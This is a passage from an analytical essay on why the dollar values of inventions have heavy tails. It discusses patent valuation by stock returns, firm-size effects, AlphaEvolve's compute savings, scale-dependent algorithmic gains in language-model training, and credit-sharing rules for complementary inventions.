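The measure that Kogan and colleagues built is the most useful one here, because market size appears in it as a separate factor. They matched about 1.8 million US patents from the years 1926 to 2010 to firms listed on the stock market. For each patent they took the firm's share-price return over the three days starting with the grant, subtracted the return of the market as a whole, and estimated how much of the remainder was due to the patent. The patent's value is then

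V = 2.27 × r × M / N,

where r is the estimated return due to the patent, M is the firm's market capitalisation (the total value of its shares) on the day before the grant, and N is the number of patents the firm received that day. The factor of 2.27 allows for the fact that investors already half expected the grant.

Before that last adjustment, a single patent with a return of 0.1 per cent is worth $2 million at a firm worth $2 billion, and $2 billion at a firm worth $2 trillion. The table shows how the two quantities are distributed across the sample, together with citations. (Each column has its own ranking, so a row does not describe a single patent.)

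| Percentile | Estimated return (r) | Citations, relative to the average for the year | Dollar value, in 1982 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.27% | 0.62 | $3.2 million |
| 90th | 0.53% | 2.78 | $22 million |
| 95th | 0.68% | 4.06 | $38 million |
| 99th | 1.07% | 8.84 | $121 million |

The 99th percentile is 38 times the median in dollars, but only 4 times the median as a share of the firm. If we fit a Pareto curve through the 95th and 99th percentiles of each column, the index is 1.4 for dollars, 2.1 for citations and 3.5 for returns. If we compare the middle half of the patents on a log scale, the variance of the returns is only about 6 per cent of the variance of the dollar values. The rest comes from market capitalisation, the number of patents granted on the same day, and the correlations among all of these.

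So nearly all of the spread in this measure lies outside the return. This is partly a result of how Kogan and colleagues estimate r. They estimate that the patent accounts for only about 1.45 per cent of the variance in a firm's return around a grant, because share prices move for many other reasons. They assume that this proportion is the same for every firm in every year, and that the true returns follow a normal curve cut off at zero, which has a thin tail. Under those assumptions, an extra 10 percentage points of return raises the estimate of r by at most 0.145 percentage points. When the biotechnology firm Genex received a broad patent on a type of protein in 1990, its shares rose by 67 per cent more than the market, but that excess return raised the estimate of r by less than one percentage point.

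The estimate depends mostly on how volatile a firm's shares are. Even if the share price moves exactly with the market, the formula gives the patent a return equal to about a tenth of the standard deviation of the firm's ordinary three-day noise. A large firm therefore gets a large dollar value for almost any patent, good or bad, that is the only one it receives that day. Kogan and colleagues tried other assumptions, including Cauchy curves, which have very heavy tails, and the resulting returns had correlations of 84 to 89 per cent with the originals. That is reassuring about patents in general, but highly correlated estimates can still differ a great deal at the extreme.

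Their regressions show the same dependence on the firm. Citations, together with the patent's technology and year, account for about 20 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of value. Adding the firm's size raises this to 71 per cent. When the comparison is limited to patents that the same firm received in the same year, the share explained is 95 per cent. Part of this dependence is arithmetic, because Kogan and colleagues calculated the value by multiplying market capitalisation by other factors. They also assigned the same value to every patent that a firm received on the same day.

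The coefficient on citations is more informative. Across all firms, a patent with twice the citations of another (strictly, twice the value of one plus the citation count) is worth about 13 per cent more. The difference is 7 per cent among firms of equal size and 0.3 per cent within one firm and year. The last figure is probably real, since Kogan and colleagues reran the analysis 500 times with random grant dates and got effects centred on zero. Most of the link between citations and dollar value therefore comes from differences between firms, because some firms have patents that are both better cited and more valuable. However, the measure of value flattens differences between patents within a firm, so the 0.3 per cent may be too low.

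Market size could also help explain why Silverberg and Verspagen found a heavier tail in money than in citations. Value probably doesn't rise steeply enough with citations to explain the gap. If value were proportional to citations raised to some power, its tail index would be the citation index divided by that power, so getting from 3–5 down to 0.6–1 would take a power of at least 3 and perhaps as high as 8. In the regressions of Kogan and colleagues, the power is 0.17. Noise in the data lowers such estimates, but noise alone is unlikely to account for so large a difference. A simpler explanation is that monetary value also depends on a second factor, which has a heavier tail and doesn't affect citations. By Breiman's lemma, that factor would set the tail of the product. Market size is the obvious candidate, but it is only a candidate because citations are an uncertain guide to technical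 merit.

The return r also depends partly on market size, because it depends on how much of the firm's business the patent touches. In November 2001 Amazon received a patent on using shopping carts to generate recommendations. Its shares rose by 34 per cent in two days, which added $900 million to a firm then worth about $2.6 billion. The patent covered nearly all of Amazon's business at the time. A conglomerate with the same book sales and a dozen other divisions would have seen a much smaller percentage gain from the same patent. A forecaster who used r to measure the quality of the invention would therefore rate the same technology lower at the conglomerate than at Amazon.

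### Firm size and the superstar effect

Market size can produce a Pareto tail in value only if market size has one itself. There is good evidence that firm size does. *Zipf Distribution of U.S. Firm Sizes* (Robert Axtell, 2001) used census data on American firms and found a Pareto distribution with an index close to 1. Economists now routinely treat firm size this way. For example, *A Simple and Powerful Diagnostic Test for Binary Choice Models* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used each firm's value added as the heavy-tailed variable required for a study of firms' decisions to innovate.

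If each invention raises its owner's value by a modest percentage, independent of the owner's size, the dollar values will have an index of about 1. This is at the upper end of the range that Silverberg and Verspagen report for money. The lower values in that range, and Sornette's 2/3 for drugs, imply heavier tails than firm size alone can produce in this way. Value might rise faster than in proportion to size. If it rose as size to the power of 1.5, an index of 1 would become 2/3. The markets for individual drugs might also be more unequal than firms are, or the best drugs might be much better medicines. The estimates might also be off by a third of a point, which is not a large error for an index based on ten groups or on a small sample of licences.

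Research on executive pay suggests that the market-size explanation needs very little variation in quality. *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), by Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier, models a labour market in which firms of very unequal size compete for chief executives who differ slightly in talent. A better executive raises a firm's value by the same percentage whatever the firm's size, so the largest firm gains the most dollars from having the best executive and outbids the rest. The second-largest firm gets the second-best executive, and so on. Using data on the pay and sizes of large American firms, Gabaix and Landier calculated that replacing the executive of the 250th-ranked firm with the best one would raise that firm's value by only 0.016 per cent, even though the best executive earns over 500 per cent more than the one ranked 250th.

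The two figures are compatible because 0.016 per cent of a very large firm is a lot of money. It is $80 million at a firm worth $500 billion and $320,000 at one worth $2 billion. In the calibrated model, firm size is inversely proportional to rank, and pay is inversely proportional to the cube root of rank. The cube root of 250 is 6.3, so the top executive earns 6.3 times as much as number 250, or 530 per cent more. Pay has a Pareto tail with an index of 3, even though talent has an upper limit.

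The 0.016 per cent figure is inferred from executives' pay rather than from observed changes of executive. It assumes that firms pay executives what they are worth, so a critic who thinks that executives largely set their own pay would reject it. This objection matters less here because the model is useful mainly as a proof that a bounded quality and a Pareto market can together produce a Pareto price.

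Firms have to compete for the best executives because an executive can run only one large firm. Inventions differ because any number of firms can use the same method once they know it, so its total value depends on their combined spending. A method that one firm keeps secret is more like an executive, because it applies only to that firm's spending. If the most able researchers also tend to join the firms that spend the most, as the model would predict, market size and quality will be positively correlated, which makes the tail in dollar value even heavier.

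### Inventions that create their own market

In the examples so far, the market, such as a fuel bill or a firm's sales, existed before the invention. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Yin (2025), in *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation*, studied a case in which much of the market did not exist beforehand. They looked at co-invention, which means building new uses on top of a general-purpose technology, in this case the web and the smartphone. In their model, a firm chooses between two kinds. Incremental co-invention improves an existing business at low cost and low risk, as when a bank builds an app. Novel co-invention introduces a new kind of product or service, which is expensive and usually fails, but occasionally pays off enormously.

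If similar firms all choose incremental co-invention, each should gain in proportion to the business it already has. In Digitopoly's *Private Returns on Technology Adoption* (2025), Greenstein writes that everyone in such an industry might gain 2, 3 or 4 per cent from going online, but nobody would gain 50 per cent. He describes tests in which researchers compared the audiences of over 2,000 American radio stations in 1993 with the same stations' online audiences in 2013. Stations that had started with more listeners ended up with more online, and Greenstein concludes that radio had seen no successful novel co-invention by then. Market size alone explains the unequal outcomes here, because the percentage gain is much the same everywhere and the stations' audiences were already unequal in 1993.

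The result for newspapers was slightly different. Among about 100 papers, those with larger circulations had disproportionately more online readers. If online readership rose as circulation to the power of 1.2, say, a Pareto tail with an index of 1.2 in circulation would produce one with an index of 1 in online readership. Market size would still explain the outcome, but the tail would be heavier online than in circulation.

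Bresnahan and colleagues compared the two kinds of co-invention across 2,400 leading online properties in 2013, about half of them websites and half smartphone apps. They classified each as incremental or novel and estimated its private value. Incremental co-invention made up about 6 per cent of the total value. The sample leaves out a long tail of small firms, but even if all the value there were incremental, the share would still be below 18 per cent. Novel co-invention made up the rest, and the researchers find that its values are distributed very differently, with rare successes accounting for the largest amounts. Five industries (four in media and entertainment, plus retail) held 97 per cent of the novel value, with targeted advertising the most important. The novel firms clustered in the San Francisco, New York, Seattle and Los Angeles regions, while the incremental ones were spread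 about as widely as existing business.

This suggests that the tail in value is not just the tail in firm size. At least 82 per cent of the value here came from projects whose returns did not grow out of an existing business. Snap, for example, had no earlier audience when it introduced disappearing messages. If an invention's value depended only on the size of the inventor's existing business, Snap's should have been worth almost nothing.

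A defender of the market-size view could reply that S should be the market the invention reaches, not the one its owner started with. Snap's potential market was every teenager with a smartphone, and Google's was the world's advertising. With S defined this way, the novel group fits V = S × h as well as the radio stations do. But we know this S only after the invention has reached its market. Snap's audience was large partly because the service was attractive, and the service became more attractive as people's friends joined. If the market is a result of the invention, S and h are no longer separate quantities, and we can attribute as much of the tail to S as we like.

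The novel share may also be large partly because of how the groups were defined. Greenstein describes a successful novel co-invention as one that many users found compelling and that created a new category or changed who led an existing market. If that description guided the classification, the biggest winners were bound to land in the novel group. The sample also consists of leading properties and contains few failures, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a novel project was to succeed. Even with a stricter classification, though, it is hard to see how companies such as Google, Facebook and Netflix could count as having earned a standard few per cent on an existing business.

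The contrast with Kogan and colleagues is partly due to which firms are in the sample. Their measure multiplies a return by the firm's existing market capitalisation, and it covers only firms with listed shares. It omits a start-up's most important invention if the patent is granted before the flotation, and gives it a low value if the patent is granted soon after. Of the US patents with a named owner granted since 1926, Kogan and colleagues could match only 44 per cent to a listed firm. The measure therefore works well for valuing improvements made by large firms, but badly for studying how small firms grow.

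So the novel group counts against a simple version of the market-size explanation, but it is not evidence for a heavy tail in efficiency multipliers, because none of the values in the study measures a reduction in the cost of a fixed task. Disappearing messages, for example, were a new thing to do with a phone, so the ratio of old cost to new cost has no obvious meaning. A method that cuts the compute bill for training a model is closer to an incremental invention, because its value is a percentage of spending that would have happened anyway.

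### A one per cent saving at Google

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a computer program, tests each version automatically, and builds on the ones that score best. According to the company's own figures in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system sped up one kernel (a small, heavily used routine, in this case for multiplying large matrices) by 23 per cent, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. The company also reports that the system found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide compute.

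If we use training time as a proxy for compute, a 1 per cent cut means an efficiency multiplier of 1/0.99, or about 1.01, and a log gain of 0.01. The recovered 0.7 per cent corresponds to a multiplier of 1.007. Under all three valuation formulas, the 1 per cent cut is worth about 1 per cent of the bill. Google DeepMind does not give the bills, so the ones in the table below are invented. Each dollar figure is the bill times 1 per cent, or times one half for a method with a multiplier of 2.

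| Annual compute bill | Saving with m = 1.01 | Saving with m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| $100 million | $1 million | $50 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $5 billion |

A 1 per cent saving is worth $10,000 a year to the smallest user, whose bill is $1 million, and $100 million to the largest, whose bill is $10 billion. The log gain is 0.01 for both. In a study of invention values, the second saving would count as a great success and the first might not appear at all. The largest user's 1 per cent saving is worth 200 times as much as a doubling of efficiency would be to the smallest user, although the doubling has about 70 times the log gain.

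Even within Google, which of the two improvements is worth more depends on how much the company spends on the computing each one affects. The kernel has the larger multiplier, but the scheduling rule applies to the whole fleet. If the fleet costs ten times as much to run as Gemini's training does, the scheduling rule is worth seven times as much as the kernel.

The kernel also has a market within the training run, which is its share of the training time. A 23 per cent speed-up gives the kernel alone a multiplier of 1.23 and a log gain of 0.21, about twenty times the log gain for the whole run. Alexander Novikov, one of the researchers, describes the same step from 23 per cent for the kernel to 1 per cent for the run in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*. If the rest of the run was unchanged, the kernel must have taken up only about 5 per cent of the original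 training time. Making it infinitely fast would then have given the whole run a multiplier of about 1.06. Google DeepMind also reports a speed-up of up to 32.5 per cent for a version of FlashAttention, a kernel used in transformer models, but gives no matching figure for a whole training run, so we cannot convert that speed-up into the forecaster's units.

Other companies have reported larger multipliers. daily.dev's *AlphaEvolve*, a short summary of a later Google DeepMind post, lists several commercial users. The payments company Klarna doubled the speed at which it trains a transformer, and Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry, got a fourfold speed-up in training a model of the forces between atoms. These claims are second-hand, the companies involved have an interest in reporting good results, and a doubling is hard to judge without knowing how efficient the old code was. But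 it is plausible that gains would be larger outside Google. Google has had good reason to tune its most expensive code already, since saving 1 per cent of that bill justifies weeks of an expert's time, whereas a firm with a small bill may still have a twofold speed-up available. If that is generally true, the largest multipliers occur where they save the least money, and a list of AI improvements ranked by dollar value would have gains of 1 per cent near the top.

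## Does an algorithmic gain have one size at every scale of compute?

So far each method has had a single multiplier, whether its user spends $1 million or $10 billion a year on compute. Some AI methods work that way, but others become more or less effective as the budget grows. For these scale-dependent improvements, the multiplier is a function m(C) of the compute budget C.

Ho and colleagues analyzed published language models and estimated that new methods produced an efficiency gain of about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later removed well-known improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. The changes they tested accounted for less than 10x overall, and adding estimates from other papers for changes they could not test brought the total to less than 100x.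 They explain the remaining factor of more than 200 by arguing that a couple of changes improve efficiency far more in large models than in small ones.

### Two curves with different slopes

To test this, they trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the adjustable weights of a network) and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, all on the same web text. They tried eight learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, at each of 11 sizes in both families. They then used the trend in the best rates to choose one for every model. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors.

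They scored each model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is never fully predictable, so they subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9. What remains is the excess loss. For the best model at each budget, it fell along these curves, with C in arithmetic operations:

- Transformer: excess loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: excess loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

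Doubling the compute therefore cuts the excess loss by 6.2 per cent for a transformer and 4.5 per cent for an LSTM. The LSTM has the smaller coefficient, but the curves cross at about 10¹³ operations, well below the range of the fits, and the transformer's lead grows with compute beyond that point. If the exponents were equal, the transformer would need the same fraction of the LSTM's compute at every scale, so a single multiplier would describe its gain.

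To find the multiplier, we set the two losses equal. If the LSTM has a budget of C and the transformer matches it with C_T, then

86.2 × C_T^(−0.093) = 39.7 × C^(−0.067), and so m = C / C_T = C^0.2796 / 4,175.

We can also give the budget to the transformer and ask how much compute, C_L, the LSTM would need to match it. In that case

m = C_L / C = C^0.3881 / 105,900.

| Budget (operations) | m if the LSTM has the budget | Log gain | m if the transformer has the budget | Log gain |
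|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 | 2.0 | 15 | 2.7 |
| 10¹⁹ | 49 | 3.9 | 220 | 5.4 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 365 | 5.9 | 3,600 | 8.2 |

(These figures are arithmetic on the published fits, not results that Gundlach and colleagues report. Rounding in the exponents alone could move the largest of them by a factor of about two.)

The bottom row uses the compute budget that the study takes as typical of notable models in 2023. Its two multipliers are both valid, but they differ by a factor of ten because a transformer reaches a lower loss than an LSTM with 1.3 × 10²² operations, and the LSTM's compute disadvantage grows as the loss falls.

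The log gain from switching to the transformer therefore depends on the compute budget. It rises by 0.64 with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget, or by 0.89 with each tenfold increase in the transformer's. On the lognormal curve used earlier, the median new method has a multiplier of 2 and the log gain has a standard deviation of 1. On that curve, one method in ten would match the transformer's multiplier at an LSTM budget of 10¹⁶ operations, but practically none would reach 3,600x. A researcher collecting log gains to judge their tail would find the transformer's log gain ordinary if it was measured on small models, but might conclude that the tail is heavy if it was measured at the scale of 2023.

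### Where the 3,360x comes from

Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² operations, Gundlach and colleagues arrive at a total gain of 3,360x over the LSTM. It breaks down as follows.

| Change | Multiplier | Log gain | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by the Kaplan recipe | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
| Kaplan recipe to Chinchilla recipe | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| Everything else in the study | 2.6 | 0.96 | 12% |
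| Total | 3,360 | 8.12 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the log gain. The 2.6x for everything else is adjusted down because the refinements gained less together than the product of their separate multipliers. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, put the scale-dependent share at 91 per cent in its summary of an earlier version, which extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ operations.

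The 3,360x total seems to assume that the newer method uses the full budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations. Gundlach and colleagues also fitted a curve for a transformer without four later refinements. According to that curve, if this transformer uses the full budget, the LSTM needs about 1,400 times as much compute to match it, which is close to the combined 1,300x gain from the two scale-dependent changes. If the LSTM uses the full budget instead, the transformer's lead is only about 230x. The total would then be nearer 600x, although scale-dependent changes would still supply about 85 per cent of the log gain.

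The change from Kaplan to Chinchilla was in how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training text, not in the kind of network. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into size. With a hundred times the compute, a developer would make the model about 29 times as large and use about 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who named their model Chinchilla, found that size and text should grow equally, by about ten times each in this example. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to the small size of the test models, a failure to count some of the parameters, and a warm-up period of fixed length at the start of training.

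Gundlach and colleagues worked out the gain on paper. They took as true the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens (pieces of text, each a word or part of one):

L = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69.

Gundlach and colleagues took the model size and amount of training data that Kaplan's recipe prescribes for a given compute budget, and calculated how much compute the best split would have needed to reach the same loss. By their formula, the best split is 2.6 times as efficient at 10¹⁶ operations, 1.0 times at 10¹⁹, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 times at 10²⁴. The gain shrinks to nothing and then grows, eventually roughly in proportion to the square root of compute. Kaplan's advice was nearly right at the scales where he and his colleagues tested it, so an experiment at 10¹⁹ operations would have shown no benefit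 from changing it. The calculation assumes that developers followed one recipe and then the other, but Gundlach and colleagues concede that for many models nobody knows which recipe the developer used.

### How far the curves can be trusted

The largest transformer in the study took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Reaching 1.3 × 10²² operations means extending its curve by nearly five orders of magnitude. If an LSTM needs 3,600 times as much compute as the transformer, its curve must extend to about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained, and it is unlikely that anyone will ever train one with that much compute.

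Most of the uncertainty in the total gain comes from the 0.026 gap between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap by 25 per cent in each direction, holding the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ operations to its measured value, the gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they held the coefficient fixed instead, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million x, but this overstates the uncertainty because it also changes the losses within the range they measured. The scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case. The first range is less alarming on the forecaster's log scale, where it runs from 6.2 to 10.5.

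The statistical error in each exponent is only about 0.001. Tuning is a bigger worry, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly anyone has tried to scale LSTMs. For example, LSTMs were normally trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Removing it lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, the same reduction would take roughly eight times the compute, if the curve holds for a model that small. Gundlach and colleagues did remove dropout, but there may be other improvements of this size that no one has found, and some of them might make the LSTM's curve steeper.

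I still expect the gap to widen with scale, because close to the measured range the transformer's advantage grows from 7.9x at an excess loss of 3.4 to 29x at 2.5. Droppo and Elibol, whom the study cites, also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs in speech models. The size of the advantage at the scale of compute used in 2023 is much less certain than its direction.

The study's largest omission is better training data, which Epoch AI thinks could account for most software progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares the move from the GPT-2 model recipe to the later OLMo-2 recipe with the move from a 2019 text collection to those of 2025. On what Patel and Han call a naive reading, most of the progress between 2019 and 2024 came from better data. The 3,360x falls short of the 22,000x by a factor of 6.5, and data could fill that gap. Even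 if the whole 6.5x came from many small, scale-invariant improvements, the two scale-dependent changes would supply 72 per cent of the log gain. However, Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill (2025) that the 22,000x may be about ten times too high, because the models with the best methods also tended to have the most compute.

### Progress against which baseline?

Suppose a company trains the same design every year and only the budget grows. The design is a mixture of experts, a transformer split into many parts, only a few of which work on any given token. Gundlach and colleagues assume that, at any scale, it is twice as efficient as a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters on every token. The company's methods therefore stay 2x better than the dense transformer and make no progress by that measure, but measured against an LSTM, the same models improve by about 63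 per cent a year.

In this example, the multiplier over the LSTM rises without any new invention, because it depends on compute and the budgets of notable models have grown by about 4.1x a year. At that pace, the rounded fits imply that the multiplier grows by 48 per cent a year if the LSTM has the budget and by 73 per cent if the transformer has it. This growth would stop as soon as budgets stopped growing, but a forecaster who saw only the 63 per cent might reasonably attribute it to a steady flow of new ideas and expect it to continue.

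Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quantifies the difference using the earlier version of the study. When compute budgets grow as they actually did, the gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400x, a doubling of efficiency about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain is only 155x, a doubling every 13 months. Almost all of that 155x comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, so progress at a fixed budget has been much slower since then.

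Progress can therefore be lumpy when counted by idea without being lumpy over time. One change of architecture accounts for 72 per cent of the log gain, but much of the gain arrived smoothly, as each increase in compute budgets added a little more to the transformer's lead. This supports a reader in the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky, who suspected that new ideas produce most of their benefit through later progress. It is also compatible with Christiano's smooth curves, provided that compute budgets grow smoothly.

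### Other gains that grow, hold steady or shrink

A smaller study reached a similar conclusion from less direct evidence. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes experiments that he, Jack Sanderson and others at the University of Chicago ran on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three improvements that they class as independent of scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5x. For changes that depend on scale, above all the transformer, they rely on published estimates of 10x to 50x or more at large budgets. (One of the three improvements, FlashAttention, saves time without reducing the number of operations, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, so 3.5x may be too high for the multiplier used here.)

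Sanderson's team tested only one model size, so they could not observe a gain changing with scale. They inferred the change from other papers and from which models had adopted which methods. Josephson suggests that compute-dependent advances might account for about 99 per cent of the total historical effect. A share that high is hard to reach on a log scale. If the small improvements come to 3.5x and the large ones to 50x, the large ones account for 76 per cent of the log gain, which is close to the transformer's share in the later study.

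The gain from mixtures of experts may also depend on scale. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fits a law in which their advantage over dense models grows with the compute budget. It predicts a gain of more than 7x at 10²² operations for a design that uses 3.1 per cent of its parameters at a time. Forethought cites another estimate, of 20x at 10²⁰ operations. If either is roughly right, the constant 2x is too low, and the company in the example would be making some progress relative to dense transformers. The example would still hold, because a forecaster could choose a mixture of experts as the baseline.

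The evidence on optimizers, the rules by which training adjusts a network's weights, is more contradictory. AdamW is the standard optimizer, and Muon is its best-known challenger. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tuned eleven optimizers separately and compared them on models of 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters. AdamW needed 1.4 times as much training text as the best challengers at the smallest size, but only 1.1 times as much at the largest, so the log gain fell from 0.34 to 0.10. Extrapolating to 7 billion parameters, the paper predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW. It also found that many earlier claims of a 2x gain came from comparing a new optimizer with a badly tuned AdamW. Correcting one setting in a popular AdamW recipe gave a gain of up to 2x, more than any of the new optimizers did.

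The shrinkage might also be a tuning error. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Muon and two similar optimizers kept an advantage of about 1.4x from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but only when their settings were adjusted correctly for model size. With the wrong rule, the advantage quickly disappeared. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a small mistake in tuning can look like a large loss of efficiency. Qiu and colleagues calculate that if the exponent is 0.05, a 2 per cent difference in loss corresponds to a 40 per cent difference in compute. By the same arithmetic, the gap between 1.1x and 1.4x corresponds to a difference of about 1.2 per cent in loss.

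Later studies have not settled the question. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) found nearly identical exponents for AdamW, Muon and a variant of Muon, which implies a constant multiplier of 1.55 for Muon and 2.01 for the variant. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) found that about nine tenths of a different variant's apparent gain at small scale came from poor tuning of the baseline. The rest of the gain grew with model size, but that trend is based on only three sizes. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that optimizers that use only the sign of each weight's gradient could beat AdamW on small models if the batches of text were large enough, but lost their lead on larger models.

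Some of the contradictions may come from the curve fitting. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate law for each of five optimizers. The exponent on model size ranged from 0.34 to 0.49, although all five laws fitted the data about equally well. Over a narrow range of sizes, a higher exponent can offset a higher coefficient, so it is hard to tell from the data which pair of values is right. They recommend giving all optimizers the same exponents and letting only a constant factor differ. This predicts larger runs better, but it cannot reveal a difference in slope because it assumes there is none. Gundlach and colleagues have less of this problem because they fixed the floor and fitted only two numbers per curve. But the same trade-off explains why their total changes so much when they change an exponent without changing its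 coefficient.

An optimizer can change the slope in principle. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) finds, in a simplified mathematical model, an exponent of 0.12 for plain gradient descent and 0.31 for a method that learns rare and common patterns at the same rate. Ramani and Jain leave open whether this carries over to large language models. Two groups have compared AdamW with SGD, an older and simpler optimizer, on small transformers. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) reports exponents of 0.021 for AdamW and 0.005 for SGD. Gundlach and colleagues saw little difference in slope, using SGD settings that another team had found to work well. I suspect tuning explains this disagreement too.

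The multiplier from better data may also fall with scale. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering the training text helps at small compute budgets, but with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

### When the multiplier depends on the budget

A few scale-dependent ideas can dominate the total log gain even if the distribution of ideas is ordinary. Suppose a field has ten ideas whose gains multiply together in full. Nine are worth 1.2x at any scale, and the tenth behaves like the transformer, worth 7x at 10¹⁶ operations and 365x at 1.3 × 10²². The tenth idea supplies 54 per cent of the log gain at the smaller budget and 78 per cent at the larger.

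If ideas change the slope of the loss curve by different amounts, the differences between their log gains grow in proportion to the logarithm of compute. This makes progress more uneven from one idea to the next, but it does not create a heavy tail in the strict sense, because at any given compute budget the log gains have as thin a tail as the changes in slope.

It also makes the important ideas hard to recognise early. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider it unsettled whether small experiments can show what will work at the largest scales, though they note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. For example, a single comparison at 10¹⁹ operations would have missed the value of Chinchilla's recipe, but a well-fitted curve could have predicted it.

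Scale dependence also means that market size S and the multiplier m are not independent, although the earlier conversion from dollars to log gains requires them to be. For a user who trains models, S is their spending on compute, which determines how much compute they can apply. A method like the transformer, whose multiplier grows with compute, therefore has its largest multiplier where S is largest.

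How much this adds to the dollar value depends on the formula. The saving formula uses the cost of doing the old work with the new method, so it needs the multiplier for an LSTM that uses the whole budget. The extra-compute formula uses what the new work would have cost with the old method, so it needs the multiplier for a transformer that uses the whole budget. The table compares users with budgets of 1.3 × 10²² and 10¹⁶ operations, at the same price per operation.

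| Valuation | Ratio of the two users' gains if m is constant | Ratio if m follows the fitted curves |
|---|---|---|
| Money saved at fixed output | 1.3 million | 1.5 million |
| Proportional to the log gain | 1.3 million | 3.9 million |
| Extra compute otherwise bought | 1.3 million | 330 million |

Under the saving formula the correlation hardly matters, since even the small user saves 86 per cent of the bill. Under the extra-compute formula it makes the tail heavier. The multiplier grows as the budget to the power of 0.39, so value grows as the budget to the power of 1.39. If compute bills had a Pareto tail with an index of 1, as firm sizes do, the values would have an index of about 0.72. All of these values would come from a single idea applied at different scales, but a forecaster who assumed that multipliers were independent of budgets would attribute the heavier tail to the multipliers,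 and might infer a Pareto distribution of ideas in which one in 28 exceeds 100x.

The correlation between S and m can also be negative. An optimizer whose advantage fades as models grow gives the least benefit per dollar of compute to the users who spend the most. The same may be true of routine tuning, as in the AlphaEvolve example. A forecaster therefore can't estimate one correlation and apply it to all AI methods.

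## What happens when improvements depend on one another?

The ten ideas in the last example kept their full multipliers whichever others were in use. Many improvements are instead complements, meaning each is worth more when the other is present. An economist who assigns dollar values to inventions that earn money only together has to decide how to divide the credit. Multipliers have a different problem, because when training methods interact, their combined multiplier differs from the product of the separate ones.

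### Who gets credit for the $100 million?

Suppose a company invents a drug that stomach acid destroys, and later invents a coating that protects the drug. Neither earns anything alone, but together they earn $100 million. If we credit each invention with what it added on arrival, the drug is worth nothing and the coating is worth $100 million. If the coating had come first, the credit would be reversed. The Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory, averages an invention's contribution over every possible order of arrival, which gives each $50 million. We could also credit each invention with the money that would be lost by removing it from the finished product. Each would then get $100 million, and the total would be twice what the product earned.

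| Rule | Drug | Coating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Shapley value | $50 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| Loss on removal | $100 million | $100 million | $200 million |

Each way of measuring value comes close to one of these rules. If investors had valued the drug at nothing, the company's shares would gain most of the $100 million when the coating arrived. If two firms owned the inventions and bargained on equal terms, they would probably split the profit equally. An inventor asked for the lowest price at which the company should sell the coating patent to a competitor would name a figure near $100 million, because without it the company would lose the whole product.

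Crediting the last part with a product's whole value concentrates measured value even if no part is a large technical advance. The coating, for example, might be a slight variation on one that other drugs already use. If a $100 million product needs ten parts, the last to arrive is credited with all $100 million. The top tenth of the parts then has all the value, which is more than the 48 to 93 per cent that Scherer and Harhoff found for the top tenth of real inventions. The Shapley value splits the credit equally among the ten parts, so the top tenth has a tenth of the value.

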